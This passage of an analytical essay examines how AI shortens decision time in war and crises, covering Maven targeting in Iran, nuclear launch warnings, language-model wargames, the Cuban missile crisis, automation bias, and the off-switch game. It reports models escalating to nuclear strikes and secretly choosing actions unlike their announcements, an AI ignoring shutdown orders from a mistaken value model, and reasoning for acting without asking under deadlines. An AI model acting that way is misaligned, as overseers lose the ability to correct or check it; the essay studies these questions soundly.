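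Technology races fall somewhere in between. A government can halt every company under its authority, as a stock exchange can halt its traders, but a race between countries has no common operator. A market pause also puts traders at little disadvantage to one another, because they all stop at once. A company that stops while foreign competitors continue can lose ground to them.

After the market closed on 6 May, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. But sales at half the earlier price stood, and Knight got trades cancelled in only six of the roughly 150 stocks its program had traded. A court or competition authority could perhaps undo the lithium contracts in the same way, if it acted before the second battery maker had closed its plants. No authority can reverse a death or make a rival forget how to build a new weapon.

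A firm that falls behind in a technology race can recover, as prices did, if it can copy the leader's system within a few months, but not if the leader has shut it out by then.

Most important moves in wars and technology races take longer than 15 seconds, so the 2010 market crash is a better guide to fast exchanges within a conflict, such as automated cyberattacks or missile warnings, than to how long the whole conflict would last.

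## What military targeting and automated escalation show

Armed forces have begun to use AI to do in seconds or minutes planning that once took their staff hours or days, although a person still gives the order to attack. This is *decision compression*, the shortening of planning and approval time when AI prepares the options. The largest example is the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, planning software made by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, puts this pace at ten times what was possible before Maven.

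### From detection to strike

CSIS, Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) and Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describe roughly the following steps.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted messages on one map | Keep the underlying intelligence records up to date |
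| Detecting | Draws a yellow box around each possible target | Check the labels |
| Ranking | Uses a language model to order targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike | Select a target |
| Matching | Compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose one |
| Approving | Sends the request to the right officers | Order the strike |
| Reviewing | Reads damage reports and produces a new list of targets within minutes | Examine the damage |

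A person can therefore step in at every stage, but the officer who orders the strike sees a target, a ranking, a weapon and a legal argument that all came from the same software. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that AI tools in such systems may also estimate the harm to civilians. An officer who wants an independent check has to look outside the system, which takes time.

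These descriptions cover what Maven can do, which may differ from what US staff did with it. A month into the war, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that it was unclear exactly how, and how much, US staff were using Maven in Iran.

### How long did anyone look?

Klare cites a White House count that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. On the first day, the average was one every 86 seconds.

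These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a target. Many people can review targets at once, and planners can prepare a list well before a war starts. If 20 people reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets in one twelve-hour shift, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 200 people, it would get nearly two and a half hours. The US has not published the number of reviewers or the time they took, so the pace of the strikes alone can't show that the reviews were hasty.

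Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot. He also said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reported that some critics see human oversight shrinking to "a mere rubber stamp". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House told the reporter Thomas Harding, for his article *AI at war in Iran*, that she worried automation bias could turn approval into a formality.

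Cooper and his critics could both be right, because a person can make the final decision without having time to check it. The best-known evidence of hasty approval comes from the war in Gaza, where Israeli intelligence staff sometimes spent just 20 seconds verifying a target that software had produced, according to reports cited by Harding. Noah Sylvia, a RUSI researcher, told Harding he expected US staff to be more involved.

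A careful reviewer would probably have found mistakes to correct. Tech Brew reports that in US military tests up to 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. The software has improved since, but these tests measured whether it could recognize objects, such as telling a truck from a tree. Judging whether the truck is a lawful target is harder and takes a reviewer more time.

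### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. A wall had separated the two for about ten years, and the school had its own website.

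US intelligence records still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, says that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to have been new technology. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that they still blamed outdated intelligence, but also cuts to the staff who protect civilians, too much reliance on AI, and a White House demand for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to settle the list of targets.

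Staff seem to have relied on AI partly because they misunderstood who was checking the intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

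AI's part in the strike is still unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Recommending a target based on a wrong record is different from choosing to attack a school, and the New Indian Express points out that nobody has shown that a machine did the latter. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

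The officials' account of Minab is more useful as evidence about time than about AI error, which has not been proven. The White House, not Iran, set the deadline for finishing the target list. The overseer therefore gave up its own time to check, whereas the second battery maker lost that time because of a rival.

More time might have saved the school if someone had used it to look at recent satellite images or search for the school online. But the analyst's warning had been in the wrong system for at least six years, and it would still have been there a week later. A merely corrigible system would have worked from the record it had and stopped when told to. An intent-aligned system would have tried to compare the record with newer images, because its commanders did not want to bomb a school. Palantir later built tools that do something like this, according to a source in Bloomberg's report.

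### Where the thousand decisions an hour came from

People discussing Maven often mention a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes Maven as helping a commander process "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", citing a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The original study, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), reports that Army leaders hoped units that fire artillery and missiles could make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour. It does not report that any unit had done so. The decisions included dismissing targets as well as choosing them, so the goal was not 1,000 strikes an hour, and a unit could meet it partly by rejecting bad targets faster.

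Probasco's team interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched one of the exercises in which the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. In these exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, compared with two hours if 2,000 people shared them.

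The army's result was a saving in staff, and a command can spend such a saving in different ways. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that before this technology, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. Suppose an analyst used to spend a ten-hour shift on one target, with 18 minutes for analysis, and software now makes collection ten times as fast:

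| Targets per shift | Time spent collecting | Analysis per target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, before the software | 9 hours 42 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1, with the software | 58 minutes | About 9 hours |
| 10, with the software | 9 hours 42 minutes | Less than 2 minutes |

The figures are illustrative. The last two rows use the same software, and the commander decides whether it gives the analyst 30 times as much time to think about each target or a tenth as much. Cooper said the aim in Iran was to make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and a commander with that aim will tend towards the last row.

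### Half an hour of warning

Maven's users were attacking, so their leaders could have given them more time. A state that detects incoming missiles can't add to the time before they land. A land-based nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less.

If a state keeps its missiles in silos whose positions the enemy knows, an attack could destroy them before it fires. Its leaders then have a reason to launch as soon as they receive a warning, while they still can. Suppose that waiting through a real attack costs them *a* in lost missiles, and launching because of a false alarm costs them *b*. If the warning is real with probability *p*, launching is better only when

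*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If starting a nuclear war by mistake is nine times as bad as losing the missiles, leaders should launch only if they are more than 90% sure that the attack is real. If they also have submarines that would survive, so that waiting would be only a tenth as bad, they need to be about 99% sure. Submarines make it safer to wait, and extra minutes help leaders find out whether the warning is real. With very little warning, they may have to choose while the chance of a real attack still seems close to one half.

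Early on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Tensions were high after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

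Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have spotted the error themselves, so we can't be certain he prevented a war. But his reasoning shows how much a few minutes can matter. The satellites' signal was strong, but he weighed it against how a sane enemy would attack, which the satellites didn't measure. A corrigible machine with orders to retaliate at such a signal would have retaliated unless someone stopped it in time.

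States have a reason to give such orders anyway. Payne, whose experiment is described below, cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. An enemy can't hope that a machine will hesitate out of fear, as a president might. The same reasoning is behind Critch's flash war, and it gives leaders an incentive, before a crisis begins, to give up the time they would have to decide during it.

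### People at the table with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a wargame that tested how autonomous weapons affect deterrence. People played the United States and its Asian allies against China and North Korea in a future crisis where all sides relied heavily on AI. The players could choose how much freedom to give their machines.

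Some players switched systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, much as a government might move an aircraft carrier. The speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because destroying a drone doesn't kill anyone.

Because this was a single game whose players knew that nobody would die, it can't show how often such escalation would happen in reality. But it does suggest why sensible people might cause it, since the setting that sent the strongest signal also left the players the least time to stop an exchange.

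### Language models in simulated crises

More recent experiments replace the human players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five models, all now long out of date, by having them run eight invented countries. Most escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear strikes. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts in a wargame about the United States and China.

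Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear-armed state in a set of 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

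In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. In games without an explicit time limit, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games that would end after a set number of turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of them. Payne warns that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios.

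These deadlines also differ from a short decision window, because they left GPT-5.2 with fewer turns to avoid losing but just as much time to think on each one. The result is therefore evidence about behavior when a last chance is near, as in the hour before the lithium offers expire, and not about how models or people reason in a hurry. Some models were also following their briefing. In one scenario, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage.

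### Why two studies disagree about nuclear use

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less support for nuclear weapons. They asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They changed which country the model advised and added sentences to the descriptions, producing 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

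Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using them ranged from 8% to 23% across the eight models. That share rose by four to eight percentage points for three models with sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a major nuclear strike as a possible response.

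Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from what each study counted. Payne's 95% is the share of games with at least one tactical strike. His games averaged nearly 16 turns, with two players choosing on each turn, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of a strike, about 47% of games would include one. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the studies were designed. Payne's models had an opponent, a history of threats and a contest to win, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single piece of advice.

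The answers were also unstable. The recommendation was the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This matters more when time is short, because a leader with two minutes to decide may ask once, take the answer as firm, and never learn that asking again could change it.

Even the language of the question can change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent had models play one side of a contest between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The models saw the same history and made one decision, in the tenth round. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

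### From models to states

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same tasks, so their results can't show whether models are more warlike than human leaders would be in those situations. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues suggests that models may be. The historical record also seems to support this, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Payne points out that 80 years is a short record, and we may have been lucky.

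States also differ from a model playing a state, because a president has generals, allies, voters and a family, and can telephone the enemy. In the nuclear benchmark, a model could not ask for more information or make a private offer, which a cautious leader would probably do first. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of the questions with a "none of the above" option, and models chose it in 19% of their answers about escalation. Across all topics, most of the alternatives that models proposed in these sampled cases resembled one of the original options with conditions attached.

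Nobody is proposing to let language models decide on nuclear war, as Payne says, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control. The experiments are better evidence of how models might behave as advisers. They show that a model may recommend threats readily, offer few concessions and give a different answer when asked again, but they can't show how often a leader would follow such advice.

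### Does AI hurry the decision to fight?

The evidence from Iran mostly concerns what happened after the US government had decided to attack. AI shortened the time between finding a target and hitting it. Nothing the officials described suggests that AI hurried the decision to go to war, which the government made at a time it chose.

Faster tactics can change a political decision by making new options available. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, on the opening US and Israeli strikes on Iran, which killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Jones thought the strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in that way without AI. A president who can order a sudden, overwhelming attack may choose war where a slow build-up would have left months to reconsider. This is plausible, but it is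 one scholar's judgment, and nobody can observe what the president would have done without the option.

Faster planning can also give a leader more time to decide. US forces take 72 hours to plan a day of air missions, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue in *Beyond Targeting* that AI could shorten this considerably. If aircraft have to reach their targets by noon on Friday, the president currently has to give the order by noon on Tuesday. If planning took 24 hours, the order could wait until noon on Thursday, leaving two more days for talks. The two authors also expect AI to alert commanders to unusual enemy behaviour, so a government might learn of a threat earlier. In 1983, software that compared the satellite signal with radar and weather data within seconds might have saved Petrov from having to guess.

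Faster attack planning can also reduce the other side's warning time. If preparations for an attack are visible, a 72-hour planning cycle gives the victim up to three days' warning, and a 24-hour cycle gives at most one. When both sides have the faster system, each gains two days to decide whether to attack but may lose two days to respond to an attack. Better intelligence can also both help and harm, because the sensors that expose a false alarm can help an enemy find hidden missile launchers.

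Tactical and political decisions are hardest to separate when a missile warning arrives, because launching in response means deciding to fight a nuclear war. If AI confirms or dismisses the warning ten minutes sooner, leaders whose submarines are safe at sea can still wait to see whether the missiles land. Leaders who would lose all their weapons in the attack would have ten more minutes to think, but they would still have to decide before the missiles' half-hour flight ended.

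## What extra time is worth, and whether AI advice can replace it

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The missiles weren't ready to fire, and Moscow didn't know he had found them, so he had days to respond instead of the minutes a launch warning allows. He secretly taped many of his meetings and officials took notes at others, so historians can follow how he and his advisers used the extra time.

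### Six days in October 1962

Kennedy had nearly made up his mind by the end of the first meeting. "We're going to take out these, uh, missiles," he told his advisers, according to the JFK Library's transcript. He meant an air strike on the missile sites. He was mainly unsure whether to bomb other targets too, or to invade. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury Secretary, thought a quick strike would give the Soviets a chance to back down, whereas a public warning would commit them to retaliate.

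That evening Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, described a course between diplomacy and attack, in which the United States would blockade further weapons deliveries and watch the island openly. He also said that the forces could strike on Saturday 20 October if the president decided on Friday, according to Naftali and Zelikow's edited transcript, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The first few days of thought therefore did little to delay a strike, because planners and reconnaissance pilots needed them anyway.

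Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, recalled in *A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that photographs taken on Wednesday showed at least 16 and possibly 32 missiles with a range of over 1,000 miles, and that military experts thought they could be ready within a week. On Thursday McNamara argued that a strike would kill several hundred Russians and bring a very strong response. Near midnight the president dictated a note for the record, printed in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001), saying that opinions had "obviously switched" from a first strike to a blockade.

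Some of them switched again overnight. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had argued on Thursday night for doing nothing, because he expected the Soviets to retaliate against West Berlin. On Friday, after a sleepless night, he wanted an air strike. Dillon and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with him, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Taylor said choosing a blockade meant giving up the air strike, because the missiles would be operational within days.

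Secretary of State Dean Rusk then had two groups write out the rival plans. The advisers spent about two hours criticising the blockade plan and little more than half an hour on the strike plan. During the afternoon, McNamara and other military representatives came to think that a strike could still follow if the blockade failed. The advisers were now deciding which policy to try first instead of choosing only one. Robert Kennedy noticed the change and firmly backed the blockade as the first step.

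On Saturday the CIA reported that 16 missiles were operational. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), Taylor called this the last chance to destroy them before the Soviets hid them, while McNamara estimated that a strike would destroy two-thirds at best. The president said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade and wanted to be able to strike by Monday or Tuesday. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*, Taylor told the other chiefs afterwards, "This was not one of our better days."

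The estimate got worse on Sunday. In Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Taylor says the military could destroy at most 90% of the known missiles, which were probably no more than 60% of the total. At those rates, an attack would have destroyed 54% of all the missiles and left about 22 of an estimated 48. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on Monday evening.

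Most of the arguments had come up on the first day. Taylor had warned that a strike would never destroy every missile, McNamara had described the blockade, and George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, had compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The later days gave the advisers time to put numbers on these points, realize that they could try a blockade first and still strike later, and consider whether they could live with what they were planning. Robert Kennedy recalled that in the first five days they spent more time on the morality of a surprise attack than on any other single matter.

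### Robert Kennedy's verdict, and the tapes

Robert Kennedy believed that a decision made in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks".

Robert Kennedy is not a neutral witness. In his memoir, he leads the supporters of the blockade against more reckless colleagues. The historian Mark White compared the memoir with the tapes and found that Kennedy favoured an invasion on the first day. He even suggested a pretext for one, to "sink the Maine again or something", referring to the American battleship whose loss helped start the war of 1898 with Spain. White gives much of the credit for the blockade to McNamara, Ball and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow.

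History News Network's *Was Robert Kennedy Really the Dove He and Arthur Schlesinger Jr. Made* goes further and calls him a leading hawk throughout. On 25 October he did propose giving Soviet personnel ten minutes to leave and then bombing the missile base. But the notes of Friday's meeting record him arguing strongly for the blockade, so his views seem to have changed more than either account suggests.

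These corrections weaken his claim to have led the doves, but they support his claim about time. He wanted an invasion on Tuesday and was leaning towards a blockade by Thursday. If his brother had demanded final advice within 24 hours, he would probably have recommended the invasion.

One case can't show what the president would have done with less time. He might have chosen the blockade on Wednesday, since McNamara was already arguing for it, and an air strike might have succeeded without starting a wider war. Evidence that emerged decades later suggests that a strike was more dangerous than anyone in the room knew. McNamara estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, but there were about 40,000, armed with short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invading army. The president and his advisers didn't discover this in six days of discussion. The case does show that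 experienced people can change their minds about a grave question within four days, mostly by going over arguments they have already heard.

Robert Kennedy thought that a president needs advisers who disagree as well as time. The government had spent more than a year preparing the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and the president's advisers had supported it almost unanimously. Robert Kennedy also thought that most great crises leave time to deliberate, which would mean that leaders waste time at least as often as they lack it.

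### What people lose when they hurry

In laboratory experiments, researchers can give people the same problem with more or less time, which isn't possible with historical cases. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between gambles within a few seconds. Under moderate time pressure, people worked faster and looked at less of the information. Under severe time pressure, they also changed their method, comparing the gambles on their most important features instead of weighing each one as a whole.

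Experts lose less than one might expect when they have less time to decide. In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003), Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to find blunders in grandmasters' chess games. The players blundered roughly a third more often in rapid games than in games at the normal, much slower pace, but blunders were rare in both. This result may not hold for a president in a missile crisis, who has had far less practice at such decisions than a grandmaster has had at chess.

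In many simple tasks, accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off. Psychologists often describe this with a curve:

accuracy = ceiling − (ceiling − guessing) × e^(−*t*/*k*)

Here *t* is the time available and *k* reflects how slowly thinking improves the answer. Suppose a guess is right 50% of the time and an answer reached with unlimited thought is right 90% of the time.

| Time available | Easier question (*k* = 1 hour) | Harder question (*k* = 24 hours) |
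| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | 90% | 75% |
| 5 hours | 90% | 58% |
| 30 minutes | 66% | 51% |

Cutting the time from 24 hours to five barely harms the easier decision but removes most of the benefit of thinking about the harder one. These numbers are illustrative, and experimenters have mostly measured such curves over seconds, so applying them to days is a guess.

Groups also need time because the information that makes a meeting worthwhile tends to come up late. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys (1994), in *Discussion of Shared and Unshared Information in Decision-Making Groups*, found that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows first. Facts known to only one member come up later, if at all, so a meeting that ends early is likely to miss them.

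More discussion can also make people's judgment worse. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, discuss climate policy and other disputed questions with one another. Residents of conservative Colorado Springs did the same among themselves. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports that most groups became more extreme and their members' views more alike. Kennedy's advisers probably avoided this because they began with real disagreements and kept them.

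Whether to take another day depends on how likely it is to improve the decision, how likely it is to worsen it, and how much harm the delay itself would do. Suppose another day has a 20% chance of replacing a bad plan with a good one and a 5% chance of doing the reverse. It is then worth taking if the harm from the delay is less than 15% of the difference in value between the plans. In 1962, the harm from delay was low until the strike force was ready, then rose as more missiles became operational.

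### Advice against a deadline

AI could have done some of the advisers' work much faster. Planning software might have estimated on the first evening how many missiles would survive a strike. But it would still have needed photographs, and pilots had to wait for clear weather to take them.

The difficulty is automation bias, which is older than modern AI. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who watched the instruments without an aid.

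Training doesn't reliably stop people from following bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 paper by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from a language model. All of them had taken a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

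A little knowledge of AI may lead people to rely too much on its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

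AI advice can still improve decisions overall. If an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and its user alone is right in 70, accepting every answer gives 90 correct decisions. A user who corrects five of the AI's ten mistakes but overrules nine of its 90 correct answers ends up with 86. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, similarly found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

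A leader with an hour to decide might therefore do best by accepting the AI's estimate without reviewing it. But then the leader is no longer a check on the AI. The leader also can know the AI's success rate only for kinds of questions that have come up many times before, and a crisis like the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba has not.

Some designs make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by requiring them to commit to their own first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several of these designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced over-reliance on AI, but people liked the most effective ones least, and extra thinking takes time. An overseer with five minutes may have to choose between using advice quickly and using it more safely.

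AI advisers may also agree with one another too easily. If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Five copies of one model that all make the same mistakes will still be right only 70% of the time. An overseer could mistake their agreement for confirmation, as the Kennedy administration may have done with its near-unanimous advisers before the Bay of Pigs.

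*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic about advice in the long run. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could earn trust through forecasts and answers to hard questions that people can later check, and that this trust might extend to questions they can't check. But they acknowledge that the pace and complexity of change could make it harder for leaders to judge between conflicting AI advice, even when much of it is sound.

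### Can AI help a group agree faster?

The best-known attempt to speed up group deliberation is the *Habermas Machine*, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticised the leading draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

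In 1962 Rusk's two groups spent much of Friday drafting, exchanging criticisms and redrafting. A system like this could have written each draft in seconds. The advisers would still have had to read the drafts and decide what was wrong with them, and it is not clear that agreeing sooner would have been better. Thursday night's majority for a blockade became a better plan partly because Bundy and Taylor attacked it the next day. An AI that looks for a statement everyone can support might have played down their objections, unless someone had told it to look for the strongest objections.

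People can also agree and still be wrong. The participants discussed questions such as the voting age, where no later event proves one side wrong, whereas leaders who order a blockade find out whether it gets the missiles removed. Organisers can't assume that people will accept an AI mediator, either. In a survey experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that Germans were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and expected it to be worse.

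AI can change individual minds quickly. In an experiment cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Such fast persuasion is useful when the AI is right, but less welcome if it is wrong or a rival controls it.

### Orders written in advance

People can also think before a crisis and leave instructions for it. On 23 October 1962 the president's advisers agreed that if Soviet or Cuban forces shot down an American reconnaissance plane, US aircraft would destroy the missile battery responsible.

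Four days later a Soviet missile brought down a plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Several advisers wanted to carry out the plan, but the president held back. Historians later learned that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission, a possibility the instruction didn't provide for. The next morning the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. An obedient machine would have carried out the instruction, just as one in Petrov's place would have followed its orders.

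A standing permission from the battery maker's managers could also apply in a case they hadn't foreseen. Suppose that, after a month of thought, they tell their AI to beat any rival's exclusive offer for lithium by 2%, up to $25,000 a tonne. The market price is $20,000, so the limit seems generous but safe. They are imagining a rival whose managers choose each offer.

The rival's AI has the same instruction. The rival opens at $20,000 a tonne, the second firm's AI offers $20,400, the rival's AI answers with $20,808, and so on. If each offer takes a minute, the second firm wins after 11 minutes with an offer of $24,867. At 10,000 tonnes a year for ten years, the firm has committed to paying about $487 million more than it would have at the opening price. Neither AI has disobeyed or exceeded its limit. A manager watching the offers would have noticed the pattern by the third or fourth and called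 someone.

Something like this has happened with much simpler software. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for more than a million dollars. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the other seller's price, and the other seller's program set its price just below the first seller's. Together these rules pushed both prices up until one copy was listed at more than $23 million. Nobody had to buy the book, so the mistake wasn't expensive.

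The managers could require their AI to stop and ask after three rounds. That would solve this case but not others, such as a supplier making the same promise to both firms or a rival bidding only to raise the firm's costs. A more general safeguard is to have the instruction expire after a short period, or cover only commitments the firm can cancel. But this leaves the managers with less protection against a rival who needs just one irreversible contract to win.

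### Letting the AI act on its overseer's values

An AI that understood why the managers wanted lithium would not need a rule for every case. It could see that they wanted secure supplies at a bearable price, recognise the bidding loop and stop bidding. That is why it is attractive to let an AI act on its own model of what its overseer values. Under decoupling, Alice's AI would do roughly this while she thinks.

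*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, compares acting at once with asking first. An action has some value *u* to the overseer, which the AI doesn't know for certain. If the AI acts at once, the expected value is the average of *u*. If it asks first, a well-informed overseer will allow the action when *u* is positive and stop it when *u* is negative. Asking is therefore never worse than acting, provided that asking has no drawbacks of its own.

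Under a deadline it does cost something. Call that cost *c*. The AI should then ask only if

*c* < the average harm that a veto would prevent

For example, suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the overseer and a 10% chance of being worth −40. Acting at once is worth 5 on average. If the overseer would veto every bad case, asking first is worth 9 minus the value lost to the delay, so the AI should ask if the delay loses less than 4. If a hurried overseer would catch only half of the bad cases, the AI should ask only if the delay loses less than 2. If the overseer would catch them all but the AI wrongly believes the chance of harm is 1%, it will act without asking whenever the delay loses more than 0.4.

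Time pressure therefore weakens the reasons for deferring to people when mistakes are hardest to reverse. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) describes a version of Dai's worry in which an AI ignores an order to shut down because its model of people's values is mistaken. Designers could require the AI to obey every shutdown order, the safeguard Christiano mentioned, but an overseer who learns of a missile launch or a signed contract afterwards can correct only the next action.

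An AI modelling Kennedy's values on 16 October, the first morning of the Cuban missile crisis, would have heard him say that he was going to destroy the missiles. It would have had good evidence that he wanted an air strike, and that day he did. Two days later, on Thursday night, he was planning a blockade. A very good AI might have predicted what he would want after several days of argument, but he could have checked that prediction only by spending those days arguing.

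A more cautious AI could take whichever action kept the most options open, then ask about the rest. On Friday afternoon Rusk described his own approach similarly, as a planned action followed by a pause in which the great powers could step back. But as with the attack on Alice's satellites, this doesn't settle every choice. Stopping ships is a use of force, and several of the president's advisers thought it would give the Soviets time to finish their missiles.

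### Are human brains still the bottleneck?

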